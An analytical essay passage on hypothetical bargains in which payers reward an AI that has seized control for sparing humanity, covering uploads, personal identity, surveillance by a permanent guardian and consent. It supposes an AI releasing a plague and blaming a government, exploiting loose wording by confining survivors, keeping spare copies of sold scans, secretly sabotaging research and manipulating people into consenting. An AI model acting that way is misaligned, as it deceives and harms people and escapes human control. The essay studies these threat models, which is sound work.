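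But kind buyers could not protect a person's other copies by buying one. Suppose ten buyers each offer the AI one star for a set of scans, and only one of them is kind. The AI sells to all ten and collects ten stars. To be the only owner, the kind buyer would have to offer more than ten stars, and would then have to trust the AI not to keep a spare. It is therefore much easier for kind buyers to make it likely that some copies of a person live well than to ensure that none live badly.

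The living Earth is different because there is only one of it. If one buyer wants Earth's people left alone and another wants the planet for something else, the AI has to choose. The AI could still spare Earth to satisfy a human buyer and sell scans of the inhabitants to everyone else, unless the human buyer's terms forbade the sale.

### Recreating people instead of paying for them

Payers might also leave the AI out. In a rescue simulation, they use their own resources to create and run a copy of the doomed people. Soares suggests that distant members of an insurance pool might prefer this, since it avoids the overhead of trading, and working out whom to recreate may be no harder than working out what to offer the AI. In a simple version described by one commenter on Matolcsi's post, friendly AIs would simulate many possible worlds, using quantum coins to vary the details. They would look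 for people about to die from any cause and move them somewhere safe.

Another commenter argues that it hardly matters if the rescuers recreate the wrong people. Someone who tried to bring back a friend by generating a random file would almost certainly produce a stranger, but that stranger would be someone's lost friend in another branch. If people in enough branches did the same, everyone would eventually be recreated somewhere. Whether a recreated person would be the original is a separate question.

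For payers who want as much human life as possible, recreating humans themselves is usually a better deal than paying an AI to spare them. If the payers' branch has a weight of one in five, as before, they must give a paperclip maximizer at least four planets to save one Earth, because 4 × 0.2 equals 1 × 0.8. If they filled those four planets with recreated humans instead, they would create the same amount of human life by weight, without having to trust the AI. At Matolcsi's price of ten planets, they could create two and a half times as much. Paying would be better only if the AI had so little use for Earth that it would accept fewer than four planets.

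A third commenter takes the idea further and asks why the buyers would want the AI to spare anyone. They could get what they want by rewarding it for killing everyone in base reality instantly and painlessly, and then running the same people in simulation themselves. To save computing power, they could toss quantum coins and run them in only some branches. This might be the easiest request for the AI to meet, because it would not have to feed, house or even scan anyone.

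Buyers would reject that outcome only if they cared about what happens to the people in base reality, and not just about the total number of human lives and how pleasant they are. Greenblatt and Matolcsi both think ordinary morality includes such a concern. It is less clear that anyone could hold it consistently. Another commenter points out that buyers who only want some human society to continue already have their own. Those who value each additional society equally should ask the AI for many Earths, and for more than a billion years.

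In a reply that is apparently his, since it echoes the original post, Matolcsi concedes that this criticism is probably right and that the preference for saving Earth "in the normal way" may be incoherent. He would keep the preference anyway, because he expects every moral theory to turn out somewhat incoherent. He pictures his conscience as a parliament in which the common-sense factions hold far more than one seat in a hundred million, which is enough to claim a few planets. Buyers without those factions would have little reason to prefer a living Earth to a rescue simulation.

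## Whether a scan or an upload counts as survival

An AI that wanted to keep its side of the bargain with as few resources as possible might scan everyone's brain and then use Earth as it liked. People would benefit only if being scanned counted as survival. Philosophers have disagreed about similar cases since the seventeenth century, when John Locke imagined the soul of a prince entering the body of a cobbler.

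### Four things an AI could do with a scan

People who discuss the bargain often treat "saving the scans" as one outcome, but it covers at least four.

- Cold storage: the AI scans people and lets them die, and nobody ever runs the scans.
- Delayed revival: the AI does the same, but somebody runs the scans later. If the buyers are aliens, that might be 50 million years later.
- Destructive uploading: the scanner takes the brain apart as it reads it, and the upload starts running straight away.
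- Copying and killing: the AI scans people without hurting them, starts the uploads, and kills the originals afterwards.

The AI would probably choose on practical grounds, such as whether its scanners could read a brain without cutting it up. On some theories of what a person is, that choice would determine who lived.

### What the theories of personal identity imply

On the bodily view, a person is a living human organism and lasts exactly as long as the organism does. An upload would be a very detailed record of someone who had died. It might have a good life of its own, but none of the four procedures would save anybody.

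On the psychological view, a person continues wherever their memories, character and intentions continue, provided the earlier mental life causes the later one in a suitable way. People would then survive destructive uploading and also delayed revival, since the gap resembles a very long general anaesthetic. Cold storage is harder to classify. A defender of this view could call people in storage unconscious rather than dead as long as somebody might wake them, but the distinction would not help them if nobody ever did.

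In *From Carbon to Silicon*, Taveira (2025) imagines a crash victim with hours to live. Doctors can scan the victim's brain and have a supercomputer run a new, brainless body, or they can attempt a dangerous transplant of the victim's brain into such a body. Someone who accepts the psychological view should choose the scan if it is safer. Someone who thinks people go where their brains go should risk the transplant, because on that view the scan would certainly kill them.

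Copies are a problem for the psychological view. Suppose the AI runs two uploads of Anna, and both remember her life equally well. If each of them were Anna, they would be the same person, but they lead separate lives from the first second. So at most one of them can be Anna, and nothing makes either upload a better candidate than the other.

In the 1950s, Bernard Williams imagined a man called Charles whose memories all match the life of Guy Fawkes. He then supposed that Charles's brother Robert had the same memories. Since they couldn't both be Fawkes, Williams concluded that matching memories wouldn't make Charles Fawkes even if he were the only one who had them. *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* mentions Charles when discussing a living brain loaded with another person's stored memories, and suggests that perhaps most people would call those memories false. If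 an AI grew new bodies for its scans on a rebuilt Earth, the people in those bodies would be in the same position.

Robert Nozick tried to keep identity while allowing for copies. *Putting your money where your self is* (Woike, Collard and Hood, 2020) breaks his rule into three conditions. A person survives only if something at the later time continues them, that continuer is close enough, and it is clearly closer than any other. If there is a tie, the original no longer exists. So Anna might survive if an AI sold one upload of her, but not if it sold identical uploads to ten buyers. Many people find it hard to believe that her survival could depend on whether somebody switched on a second computer far away.

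Nozick also thought there was no single correct measure of closeness, and that how a person weighs body, memory and character helps determine what that person is. On this view, two people could go through the same scanner and one could survive while the other died, because they had different conceptions of themselves.

Derek Parfit concluded from cases like these that identity is not what matters in survival. If Anna splits into two uploads, neither is Anna, but each has the psychological connection to her that makes survival worth caring about, so splitting should hardly count as dying. He thought people could rationally regard such an outcome as about as good as ordinary survival, even if the original lived on briefly beside the copy and then died.

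Others hold the further-fact view, that identity depends on something beyond body and psychology, such as a soul. The table assumes that uploads are conscious.

| View | Cold storage | Delayed revival | Destructive uploading | Copying and killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | Death | Death | Death | Death |
| Psychological | Death, or a sleep that never ends | Survival, if only one copy runs | Survival, if only one copy runs | Usually death for the original |
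| Nozick | Death | Survival for people who count an upload as close enough, if only one copy runs | The same | Probably death, since the original was the closer continuer while both existed |
| Further fact | Probably death | Nobody could tell | Nobody could tell | Probably death |
| Parfit | As bad as death | About as good as survival | About as good as survival | About as good as survival |

Copying and killing is the hardest case to agree on. Suppose the AI scans a man in his sleep and its factories kill him a week later. All that week he has as much reason to be afraid as anyone about to die, and it might not comfort him that an upload is already living happily elsewhere. A follower of Parfit would answer that only a week of memories is lost, as might happen after a blow to the head, and nobody calls that death. But if the gap between scan and death shrinks to a second, the case is almost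 the same as destructive uploading. Anyone who calls one death and the other survival has to explain why that second matters so much.

### Whether an upload would feel anything

If uploads are not conscious, running them would preserve nobody's experience, even if they talked exactly as the dead people used to. Whether uploads are conscious is a separate question from whether they are the same people who died. An upload of Anna could have experiences and still be a new person who only seems to remember being her.

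Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on what the parts of a brain do, not what they are made of. The philosopher David Chalmers defends a similar conclusion by imagining surgeons who replace a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that send the same signals at the same moments. The patient behaves as before and still describes vivid colours and pains. If the chips can't support experience, the patient's experience must either vanish all at once when the surgeons replace some particular neuron, or fade while the patient thinks clearly and notices nothing. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that the experience would remain.

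Opponents reply that a simulation usually lacks the powers of what it simulates. John Searle pointed out that nobody gets wet when a computer simulates a storm. He also imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers are perfect, but Searle argued that nothing in the room understands them. Integrated information theory raises a similar doubt. It ties consciousness to how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another, and its main proponents conclude that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, whatever program it ran.

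Even if Chalmers is right, the argument covers only uploads that reproduce the brain in fine detail. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) defines a whole-brain emulation as a computer system that mirrors the brain's causal structure "to a selected level of detail". An AI with no concern for people would select the least detail that the other parties to the bargain would accept. A program that predicted what Anna would say might satisfy her relatives but lack most of the structure the argument relies on.

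A poor emulation that was conscious might be worse than one that felt nothing. Bradley and Saad imagine engineers building an emulation called Emma from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma spends the equivalent of about a million years in states resembling dreams or psychosis before she can think coherently. She begins as an average of many brains, so a scan of one person might start in better condition. But an AI that adjusted eight billion scans by trial and error could put people through something similar, and the AI's trading partners might not find out if they looked only at the finished uploads.

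### What philosophers and the public think

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers completed. One question asked whether uploading that replaces the brain with a digital emulation is survival or death. Of the roughly one thousand who answered it, 54.2 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that it is death, and 27.5 percent the view that it is survival. The remaining 18.4 percent gave a different answer.

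The majority against uploading is surprising at first, because the psychological view of identity was the most popular in the same survey, with 43.7 percent support against 19.1 percent for the biological view and 14.9 percent for the further-fact view. But respondents were less doubtful about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, which only 40.1 percent called death and 35.2 percent called survival. Both machines preserve a person's psychology without keeping the original brain, but the teletransporter produces another living brain, so much of the extra doubt about uploading is probably doubt about computers. 67.1 percent thought that Searle's room does not understand Chinese, but more respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious (39.2 percent) than rejected or leaned against it (26.8 percent).

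Only 23 percent of the philosophers in the target group completed the survey, and the share who think uploading kills people is not the probability that it does. But the survey might be useful evidence for an AI trying to predict what thoughtful humans would reward.

Other people also seem to give psychology the most weight. Woike and colleagues asked 1,525 participants about imaginary accidents that split one person into two. Participants divided compensation money or settled an inheritance, and said who the original was. Most relied mainly on memory, personality and psychology, with some weight for the body and social relations. Many named both successors as the original. Two different people can't both be identical to the original, but this answer resembles Parfit's view that a person who splits has two successors worth caring about.

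In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) showed 128 people video clips about two uploaded characters, one from a television drama and one from a video game. Thirty-eight percent said they would upload if their bodies were dying, compared with just over a quarter of 82 people in a 2020 survey. Most worried that the upload would not truly be them, and only 28 percent would accept surviving as a copy. Yet most thought the new existence would be worth living. The sample was small, and there was no control group to show how much the clips influenced the answers.

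These people imagined a choice between uploading and a death that was coming anyway. An AI that uploaded everyone so it could use Earth would be forcing that choice on them.

Attitudes also vary widely. An earlier *study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*, with 952 participants, found more acceptance among people who were anxious about death and among science fiction fans, and more condemnation among older people. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, with 1,007 participants, found the least moral approval among people who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their existence mattered. Both measured moral approval, so neither shows who thinks uploading is survival, but they suggest that a single rule for everyone would go against many people's deepest beliefs. One respondent to Redwood Research's notes expects many religious people would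 rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens.

### How writers on the bargain count these cases

Greenblatt's estimate that about half of humanity would die in a takeover depends on what counts as dying. In Redwood Research's notes, he counts an upload as a death unless the person consented or would be fine with it on reflection. People might object because they think the procedure kills them, or because they strongly dislike what happens to them as uploads. He also counts as dead some people whose bodies are still alive, for example if the AI has rewired their brains to make them approve of it.

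In the discussion below the notes, he agrees that storing an upload and never running it amounts to death. He expects this to be rare, because running some uploads takes so few resources that almost any motive would be enough. He defines extinction as the death of every human within 300 years as a result of the takeover. Under this definition, it is unclear how to classify a population that is still in storage after 300 years but is revived by aliens 50 million years later.

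His definition depends on what people would accept, so it doesn't require a theory of identity. Nozick could defend this, since he thought people's conceptions of themselves help determine whether they survive. On the bodily view, people who willingly entered the scanner would still die.

One respondent objects that consent might mean little, because the AI could leave people to choose between death, a modest life in their bodies, and a vastly richer life as uploads. The respondent expects most people would choose uploading on reflection, but calls this ambiguous consent at best. The respondent also thinks most people, given their present beliefs, would consider the result closer to death than to survival. Greenblatt replies that counting every upload without informed consent as a death would barely change his numbers.

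Soares is stricter about what counts as survival. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, he says an AI that stores brain scans for sale has already killed us, no matter what benevolent aliens later do with the scans. In a reply to Greenblatt, he expects most versions of this plan to include a step that most people would call death. He concedes that the ordinary concept of death becomes doubtful if the AI sells several copies of a person, or if aliens distort someone's mind before restoring it. He treats the matter as a tangent and doesn't think it worth a caveat when warning people about AI.

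In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi's lower payment for uploads depends on his superintelligent advisers assuring him that the uploads have experiences like ours. He doesn't say whether they would also have to be the same people as the humans who were scanned.

He wants to populate the tests with actors, or with imitation people who feel nothing, which complicates the condition about experience. If a computer can produce such imitations, convincing behaviour doesn't show that an upload is conscious. An AI in a test might also upload humans who never felt anything, and the uploads would presumably feel nothing either. The payers could not judge the AI by examining those uploads, so they would have to work out whether the same method would have preserved the experiences of real people.

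### Who would bear a mistake

The AI only has to predict what the other parties to the bargain count as survival, whether or not they are right. If they mistakenly believe that people survive uploading, the AI could kill everyone by uploading them and still receive everything they promised. Nobody could discover the mistake by asking the uploads. An upload of Anna would remember entering the scanner and say that she had survived, even if it were a new person. It might also say that it felt fine even if it felt nothing.

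The opposite mistake can also kill people. Suppose the payers offer a ten-millionth of their resources for sparing Earth, and offer that amount times their confidence that uploading is survival for running uploads. On the earlier estimates, an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount gives up 10⁻⁹ of its own to spare Earth and 10⁻¹² to run uploads. Its choice then depends on the weight of the payers' branch, as follows.

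| Payers' confidence that uploading is survival | The AI spares Earth above a weight of | Below that, it runs uploads down to a weight of |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 101 | It never runs uploads |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 81 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 11 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 100% | It never spares Earth | 1 in 100,000 |

Matolcsi's offers match the 20 percent row, though he doesn't derive them this way. At a weight of one in 50, that row and the 90 percent row lead to different outcomes. The more doubtful bidders get Earth spared, while the more confident ones get everyone uploaded. If uploading is death, the confident bidders have caused eight billion deaths that a lower offer for uploads would have prevented.

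At a weight of one in 500, payers with no confidence in uploading secure nothing, and everybody dies. Payers with 1 percent confidence at least secure uploads, and their small offer hardly affects the chance of saving Earth. So payers have good reason to offer a little for uploading unless they are sure it is worthless or harmful. For anyone who wants to keep a body, the most dangerous view is complete certainty that uploading counts as survival, because then no offer, however large, would lead the AI to spare Earth.

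### Terms that avoid the question

Payers could make the reward conditional on people continuing to live in their own bodies. Every theory in the table counts that as survival, as long as the AI leaves their minds alone. The terms would have to specify the original bodies, or the AI could scan people and grow new bodies for the scans. This condition protects people from the payers' mistakes about uploading, but it amounts to the first row of the table. If the AI won't give up enough to keep people's bodies alive, they also lose the chance of surviving as uploads.

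The AI's bargaining partners could instead ask it to preserve the brains themselves, perhaps frozen, until someone could revive them or offer their owners new bodies. That would suit people who think they go where their brains go, and would leave the choice between a transplant and a scan for later. It would not satisfy strict believers in the bodily view, who would say the organism had died. The AI would also have to collect every brain before its industry killed people, so preservation might save little time compared with scanning.

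Those offering the reward could leave the question to each person by rewarding uploads only when the person had consented. This would respect the differences the surveys found, but it could not save someone who consented because of a false theory. It would also need a separate rule for children. Roughly a quarter of humanity is under fifteen, and few of them could give informed consent to something their parents might regard as death. Greenblatt's alternative of asking what people would accept on reflection covers children, but someone would have to predict their answers, and an AI could manipulate adults into agreeing.

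Much would depend on how the terms required the AI to treat people who refused uploading. If it could let them die, many would probably agree to be uploaded out of fear. If it had to keep them alive on Earth, it would lose nearly as much by sparing a million people as by sparing eight billion, because most of the loss is the delay caused by building its industry around a habitable planet. Once it had accepted that delay for the few who refused, it would gain very little by uploading everyone else.

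## What life on a protected Earth would be like

In the best ordinary outcome of the bargain, which is the one Matolcsi wants, the AI accepts the delay and leaves everyone in their bodies on a living Earth. People keep their homes, governments and disputes, and the AI takes everything beyond the atmosphere. Matolcsi's terms keep these people alive and forbid them to build a rival to the AI. Much else about their lives, including how closely the AI would watch them, depends on how the AI interprets a few ordinary words in those terms.

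### One planet and its sunlight

People would have plenty of energy at first. Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, and humanity uses about 20. But if energy use rose by 2 percent a year, it would reach 1 percent of the incoming sunlight in about 225 years. If people got that energy from nuclear fusion, the waste heat would warm the planet nearly as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. A civilization confined to Earth would therefore have to stop increasing its energy use early in the billion years, though it could still grow richer by using energy better.

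The AI would also have to keep sunlight reaching Earth without overheating it. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* considers a gap in the solar collectors, but a gap would not be enough, because machines that run on sunlight eventually release the energy as heat. If the collectors surrounded the Sun inside Earth's orbit and gave off heat evenly in all directions, Earth would get its usual sunlight through the gap, plus about the same amount of energy in infrared radiation. It would absorb more than twice as much heat as it does now, and nobody could live there. The AI would have to send its waste heat elsewhere or shield Earth from it.

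*On Eating the Sun* argues that machines will have largely consumed the Sun within 10,000 years. Competing powers would each want more machines than their rivals. A single power in control might also convert the Sun into machines, since it could turn them into other machines later.

Matolcsi's terms don't mention the Sun, but an AI that consumed it could still light Earth artificially. Doing so for a billion years would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of hydrogen fuel, a little over a millionth of Earth's mass. The AI would also have to stop Earth from drifting outwards as the Sun lost mass.

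### Whether people could leave

The terms as written give people only Earth. One commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* thinks a trade could fairly easily secure the whole solar system for humans, if they were willing to wait. Another commenter is more doubtful, because everyone wants matter and energy. If the AI hands some over, it loses about as much as the humans gain, and the trade itself uses up a little more.

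The first commenter seems right that the AI would give up very little by handing over a star once its early expansion was over. But the second commenter's point explains why the AI's bargaining partners might not ask for one. Sparing Earth is enough if they mainly want to stop people from being killed, and they can use their own planets if they want more room for human life. The survivors would get Mars only if some of these partners specifically wanted them to have it.

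Security could be a bigger obstacle to leaving Earth. People could hide a laboratory on an asteroid, and the AI would find scattered settlements harder to watch than a single planet. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers using superintelligent surveillance to keep order as people spread through the galaxy. The AI could let people travel under similar surveillance, with a guardian aboard every ship. It could also decline to do so, since the terms of the bargain cover only Earth.

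### Children and changes to the body

Matolcsi wants people to go on having children, but doesn't say how many. If the population grew by 1 percent a year, there would be more than one person for every square metre of land within a thousand years. If people stopped ageing and hardly anyone died, even the current rate of about 130 million births a year would add 130 billion people in that time. Either the AI or human governments would have to limit births, and it is unclear which.

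The population might also shrink. If each generation were a fifth smaller than the last, eight billion people would fall to a few dozen in about 85 generations, or roughly 2,500 years. The core terms require the AI to stop people from wiping themselves out with a new technology, but they don't cover a decline caused by low birth rates. However, Matolcsi's offer of two planets for permanently keeping some people alive and free would give the AI a reason to prevent the decline. It could make raising children easier, or raise some itself from stored embryos. It could hardly force anyone to become a parent, since that would conflict with keeping people free.

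The AI would probably place the strictest limits on people who wanted to modify their own minds. Someone who connected their brain to a powerful computer, or ran a thousand fast uploads of themselves, might amount to a rival AI. Parents might also have children clever enough to design one. The AI could let people live for centuries or grow gills, but it would have good reason to stop them from becoming much more intelligent.

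### A guardian that never leaves

The AI would have to watch humans for as long as they exist to prevent rival AIs. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed that people deliberately build such a guardian. This "AI Nanny" would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to powerful surveillance systems throughout the world, online and in physical places, and would control a huge number of robots. It would also block any technology that threatened its ability to do its job.

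| | Goertzel's Nanny | Matolcsi's guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Humans design it | It seizes power, then rewrites its own code |
| Time in charge | At most 200 years | At least a billion years |
| Disease, involuntary death and scarcity | It must help to abolish them | It may leave them alone, but can earn more by reducing them |
| Actions that a strong majority would oppose | It has a strong inhibition against them | No general rule |
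| Mistakes about its goals | It must be open to the view that it has misread them | No rule |
| What comes afterwards | It hands control to a more intelligent AI | Unspecified |

Goertzel chose the name "AI Nanny" because a nanny looks after children until they grow up, then leaves. The argument for building one rests on the premise that a permanent or very long ban on new technologies would be undesirable. Goertzel still accepts that the idea is odious, but defends it as a necessity, like government. Matolcsi's guardian would stay at least five million times as long as this temporary Nanny. Goertzel's academic paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that would hold back vastly superhuman AI for ever, which is closer to what the survivors of a takeover would get.

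A mistake in the guardian's design could last just as long. Goertzel imagines someone noticing a fatal flaw in the Nanny shortly after people switch it on, when they can no longer undo it. According to *Nanny AI*, a short reference article, the AI safety researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making a friendly AI. In the bargain, the AI would have to do that work, and the people living under it would have no agreed way to correct the AI.

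Matolcsi asks for minimal intervention, but it is unclear what the AI should minimize. It could publish a list of forbidden research and enforce it, which would restrict many people who would never have built anything dangerous. Or it could let everyone study anything and secretly make the dangerous experiments fail. Secret sabotage would stop fewer people, but scientists could never be sure whether an experiment failed because their idea was wrong or because the AI interfered.

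A more intelligent guardian could safely step in later. Goertzel compares the Nanny's task to that of a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps, and a superintelligence would have a much larger advantage over humans. Daily life under it might therefore involve fewer prohibitions than life under the Nanny. It would still involve at least as much surveillance, because the AI could safely wait until the last moment only if it knew what everyone was doing. *Living with AI* (Price and Vold, 2018) discusses this kind of trade-off between safety and autonomy, which the AI would settle here by putting its own safety first.

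### What the guardian could ignore

The guardian could watch everything and still do very little for people. Forethought describes the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its citizens from attack. Matolcsi's guardian could do even less, ignoring murder and war unless they threatened human extinction.

The AI could probably ignore tyranny as well. If a human government imprisoned its critics, the AI might reason that it had left everyone free and that other people had taken their freedom away. Anyone who thinks "freely" covers that case would want the AI to overthrow the government, which would not be minimal intervention.

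Whether the AI would protect humans from natural disasters depends on which of Matolcsi's requests it follows. The code he wants it to adopt covers only people wiping themselves out with new technology, but later in the post he asks it to prevent other threats to humanity's survival in general. An asteroid about ten kilometres across, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, hits Earth perhaps once every hundred million years. Under the broader request, the AI might have to deflect ten of them over a billion years, which the code alone would not require it to do.

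Ordinary deaths would matter much more. About 60 million people die each year, mostly from disease and old age. If that continued for a billion years, 60 million billion people would die, more than seven million times as many as the AI spared when it took over.

People might cure most diseases themselves, but the guardian would have taken away some of their tools. Medical researchers already use AI to look for drugs, and some methods for making vaccines would also help someone make a plague. If the guardian banned this research and then let people die of diseases the research would have cured, it would not be leaving them alone in the ordinary sense. It could make up for the ban by supplying the cures, and Matolcsi's ten extra planets for improving Earth would reward it for doing so.

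The more the AI helped, however, the less it would be leaving people alone. Matolcsi hopes that people will keep improving Earth themselves, and the AI's help would leave them less to do. A cure for ageing would transform families, inheritance and politics. It would also make limits on births unavoidable, and might let a dictator rule for thousands of years. The AI would then have to manage these effects or watch people suffer from changes it had introduced. Goertzel's Nanny has a mandate to help with disease, death and scarcity, so it would at least have a reason to intervene. Matolcsi's guardian would have to judge each case by what the payers would approve of and the inhabitants would tolerate.

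### Whether Earth lasts a billion years

The Sun grows about 10 percent brighter every billion years, and most estimates suggest that Earth will become too hot for complex life between one and two billion years from now. Plants may start dying out earlier, because rocks remove carbon dioxide from the air faster in a warmer climate. In some older models, it falls too low for most plants in about 600 million years. Matolcsi's "at least a billion years" is therefore close to the time Earth would naturally remain habitable for complex life, and might be longer. He doesn't give this as his reason for choosing the number.

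People could outlast these changes with some engineering. A sunshade that blocked 9 percent of the sunlight would cancel out a 10 percent brightening. Moving Earth about 5 percent farther from the Sun, or roughly seven million kilometres, would have the same effect. A civilization with hundreds of millions of years to prepare could probably manage either, but it would have to work in space, which the terms give it no right to do. To protect people for longer, the payers would have to let them leave Earth, or require the AI to keep Earth habitable.

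It is also unclear what people could count on after the billion years. Matolcsi wants the AI to commit "never to harm the humans", but its promise of a free life on Earth would expire. Read literally, the terms would then let the AI evict everyone or end their freedom, as long as it didn't hurt them. The offer of two planets is stricter in this respect, because it requires the AI to leave some people alive and free "permanently".

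### A reserve that meets the same wording

An AI could satisfy much of this wording with something far poorer. It could keep five hundred people in farming villages on one island, seal the island off from the heat of its factories, and use the rest of the planet for industry. By an old rule of thumb in conservation biology, a population needs about 50 breeding adults to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to keep its genetic variety in the long term, so the islanders might survive for a very long time. They would be humans living on Earth, free to do as they liked within the limits of the island.

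The AI would hardly ever have to intervene on an island of farmers without electricity, because they couldn't build a rival AI. If "minimal intervention" means intervening as rarely as possible, the island would meet the bargain's terms better than a free Earth with universities and chip factories.

The island would earn the AI at most two planets, since almost everyone else would have died. But the AI could also confine people without killing anyone. At the population density of the city of Manila, all eight billion people would fit into about 190,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Great Britain. A shelter of the kind Redwood Research describes could therefore hold everybody if it were that large. The AI might then ask for the full ten planets, arguing that it had killed nobody and that everyone still lived on Earth.

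One commenter on Matolcsi's post feared a "meager existence on a caged Earth". The difference between that and the life Matolcsi has in mind depends on a few words.

| Matolcsi's word | On a free Earth | In a bare reserve |
|---|---|---|
| "some" human population | Everyone who survives the takeover, and their descendants | A few hundred people |
| "on" Earth | Anywhere on the planet | Somewhere on the planet |
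| "freely" | People choose where to live, what to study and how to govern themselves | People do as they like inside the boundary |
| "minimal" | The AI restricts each person as little as it can | The AI steps in as seldom as it can |
| "harm" | Includes taking away people's homes and knowledge | Covers only injury and death |

Those offering the reward could fix the first two fairly easily by making it conditional on the AI sparing everyone then alive and letting people use the whole planet. "Freely" is harder to replace, because the guardian has to forbid some things and nobody can list them all in advance. The offer could require that people remain free to do whatever they could do in 2024, apart from building dangerous technology. That would rule out the villages and the crowded shelter, but it might also encourage the AI to keep the world as it was in 2024, which over a billion years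 would be a fixed way of life too.

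## Whether the survivors would endorse the outcome

People on a protected Earth might be healthy, well fed and free to travel and still wish the AI had never taken over, while people packed into a shelter might say they were content. Anyone who bargains for the survivors and wants to do right by them has to decide whose opinion of the outcome counts and when to ask for it.

### Three tests that can disagree

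Matolcsi's terms for improving Earth, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, give a say to the payers, the inhabitants and, indirectly, the people of 2024. In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt looks instead at what the people concerned would accept on reflection. These ideas suggest three tests:

- whether people today would accept the outcome if somebody described it to them in advance;
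- whether the survivors approve of it while they are living it;
- whether the survivors would approve if they had all the facts and could think about them freely.

Suppose an AI takes over by releasing a plague that kills a tenth of humanity. It blames a government it has just destroyed, supplies a cure, then leaves everyone alone. Hardly anyone today would accept this outcome. The survivors might be grateful to the AI for the rest of their lives, but most would probably be horrified if they learned that it had released the plague. The outcome is acceptable only if we judge it by what survivors think at the time.

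Another outcome might be unacceptable only to people today. Suppose the AI cures ageing and strictly limits births. Many people now would find the limit intolerable. Four hundred years later, people might think of it much as we think of speed limits. If they still thought so after hearing every argument against it, the objections from 2024 would look like a failure of imagination.

An AI could also do exactly what Matolcsi asks and still let people die of diseases it could easily cure. Matolcsi would accept this in advance, but a mother whose child was dying would not. She would be angrier if she learned how little the AI would have given up to save the child.

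Each test has a weakness. If those bargaining with the AI rely on the opinions of people today, they guard against an AI that changes what humans want, but they also hold the survivors to today's tastes for a billion years. If they rely on what survivors say, they respect the survivors' own views, but the AI controls the conditions under which the survivors answer. Informed approval is closest to what most people mean by endorsement, but nobody can observe it directly, so somebody has to predict it.

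Being glad to be alive is a much lower standard than any of these. A woman whose grandparents met as refugees can be glad she exists without approving of the war that brought them together. At 25 years to a generation, a billion years would contain 40 million generations, so nearly everyone who lived under the AI would owe their existence to the takeover in the same way. Their gladness would be little evidence that the takeover was acceptable.

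### How people come to accept less

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster studied adaptive preferences, which people form when they stop wanting something because they can't have it. The title refers to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from those formed by learning. Someone who prefers the country after trying city life will probably still prefer it if a flat in the city becomes available, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse once the option returns.

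Survivors might sincerely say that they had no interest in other planets. But if the AI then let people leave Earth and half of them started building ships, that would show that their earlier contentment had come from being unable to leave.

The economist Amartya Sen found a similar pattern among people in severe poverty. He cites a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but very few of the widows did, although widows were generally more deprived. Sen concluded that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well people are doing, and that we should look at what they are able to do and be.

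An AI could benefit from this kind of adaptation without lying to anyone. The first generation of survivors would remember running their own affairs, but their great-grandchildren would have no such memory to compare their lives with. They would also have grown up hearing, perhaps correctly, that a rival AI could kill them all.

Still, contented people can be right about their own lives. People who lose the use of their legs often rate their lives higher than others expect, and they know more about living that way than the others do. Survivors would also know things about life under an AI that nobody today can know. If those bargaining for the survivors dismissed every favourable answer as adaptation, they would be ignoring the only people who had experienced the outcome.

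The payers would, however, need to allow for the AI's influence on the survivors' answers. Suppose the payers start out thinking that an outcome is equally likely to be good or bad for people, and that people free of the AI's influence would approve of 90 percent of good outcomes and 10 percent of bad ones. If the payers then learn that the survivors approve, they should be 90 percent confident that the outcome is good. But if the AI can get survivors to approve of 80 percent of bad outcomes, the payers should be only 53 percent confident, barely above the 50 percent they started with.

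Complaints from the survivors would be more informative than approval. An AI that can produce approval has no reason to leave a loud opposition in place, so if newspapers attacked the AI and parties campaigned against it, the survivors would probably still be thinking for themselves. The AI's trading partners should therefore worry more about a planet where nobody complains than about one with open opposition.

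### Consent that an AI can produce

An AI might also persuade people to accept an outcome. In *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a story by the pseudonymous Iceman, a superintelligent AI has to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies", and can do this best by uploading them. Its rules forbid it to upload anyone without consent, so it works out what would persuade each person and fills the virtual world with friends made to suit them. Each upload also leaves ordinary life a little emptier for those who remain. Eventually nearly everyone agrees. Some readers consider this a horror story, while others would gladly be uploaded.

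The AI in the story follows its rule, but the rule does little to protect people from an AI that can predict how they will respond to anything it says. Requiring informed consent would help, though perhaps not enough, because an AI could tell people only the truth and still choose which truths they heard, in what order, and from which friend.

Greenblatt's definitions in Redwood Research's notes depend heavily on the word "informed". If people made an informed decision to stop existing when they could have carried on, or to turn themselves into something very inhuman, he would not call it extinction. This respects people's right to choose, and it also means an AI could end humanity without causing extinction in his sense, as long as it persuaded everyone fairly.

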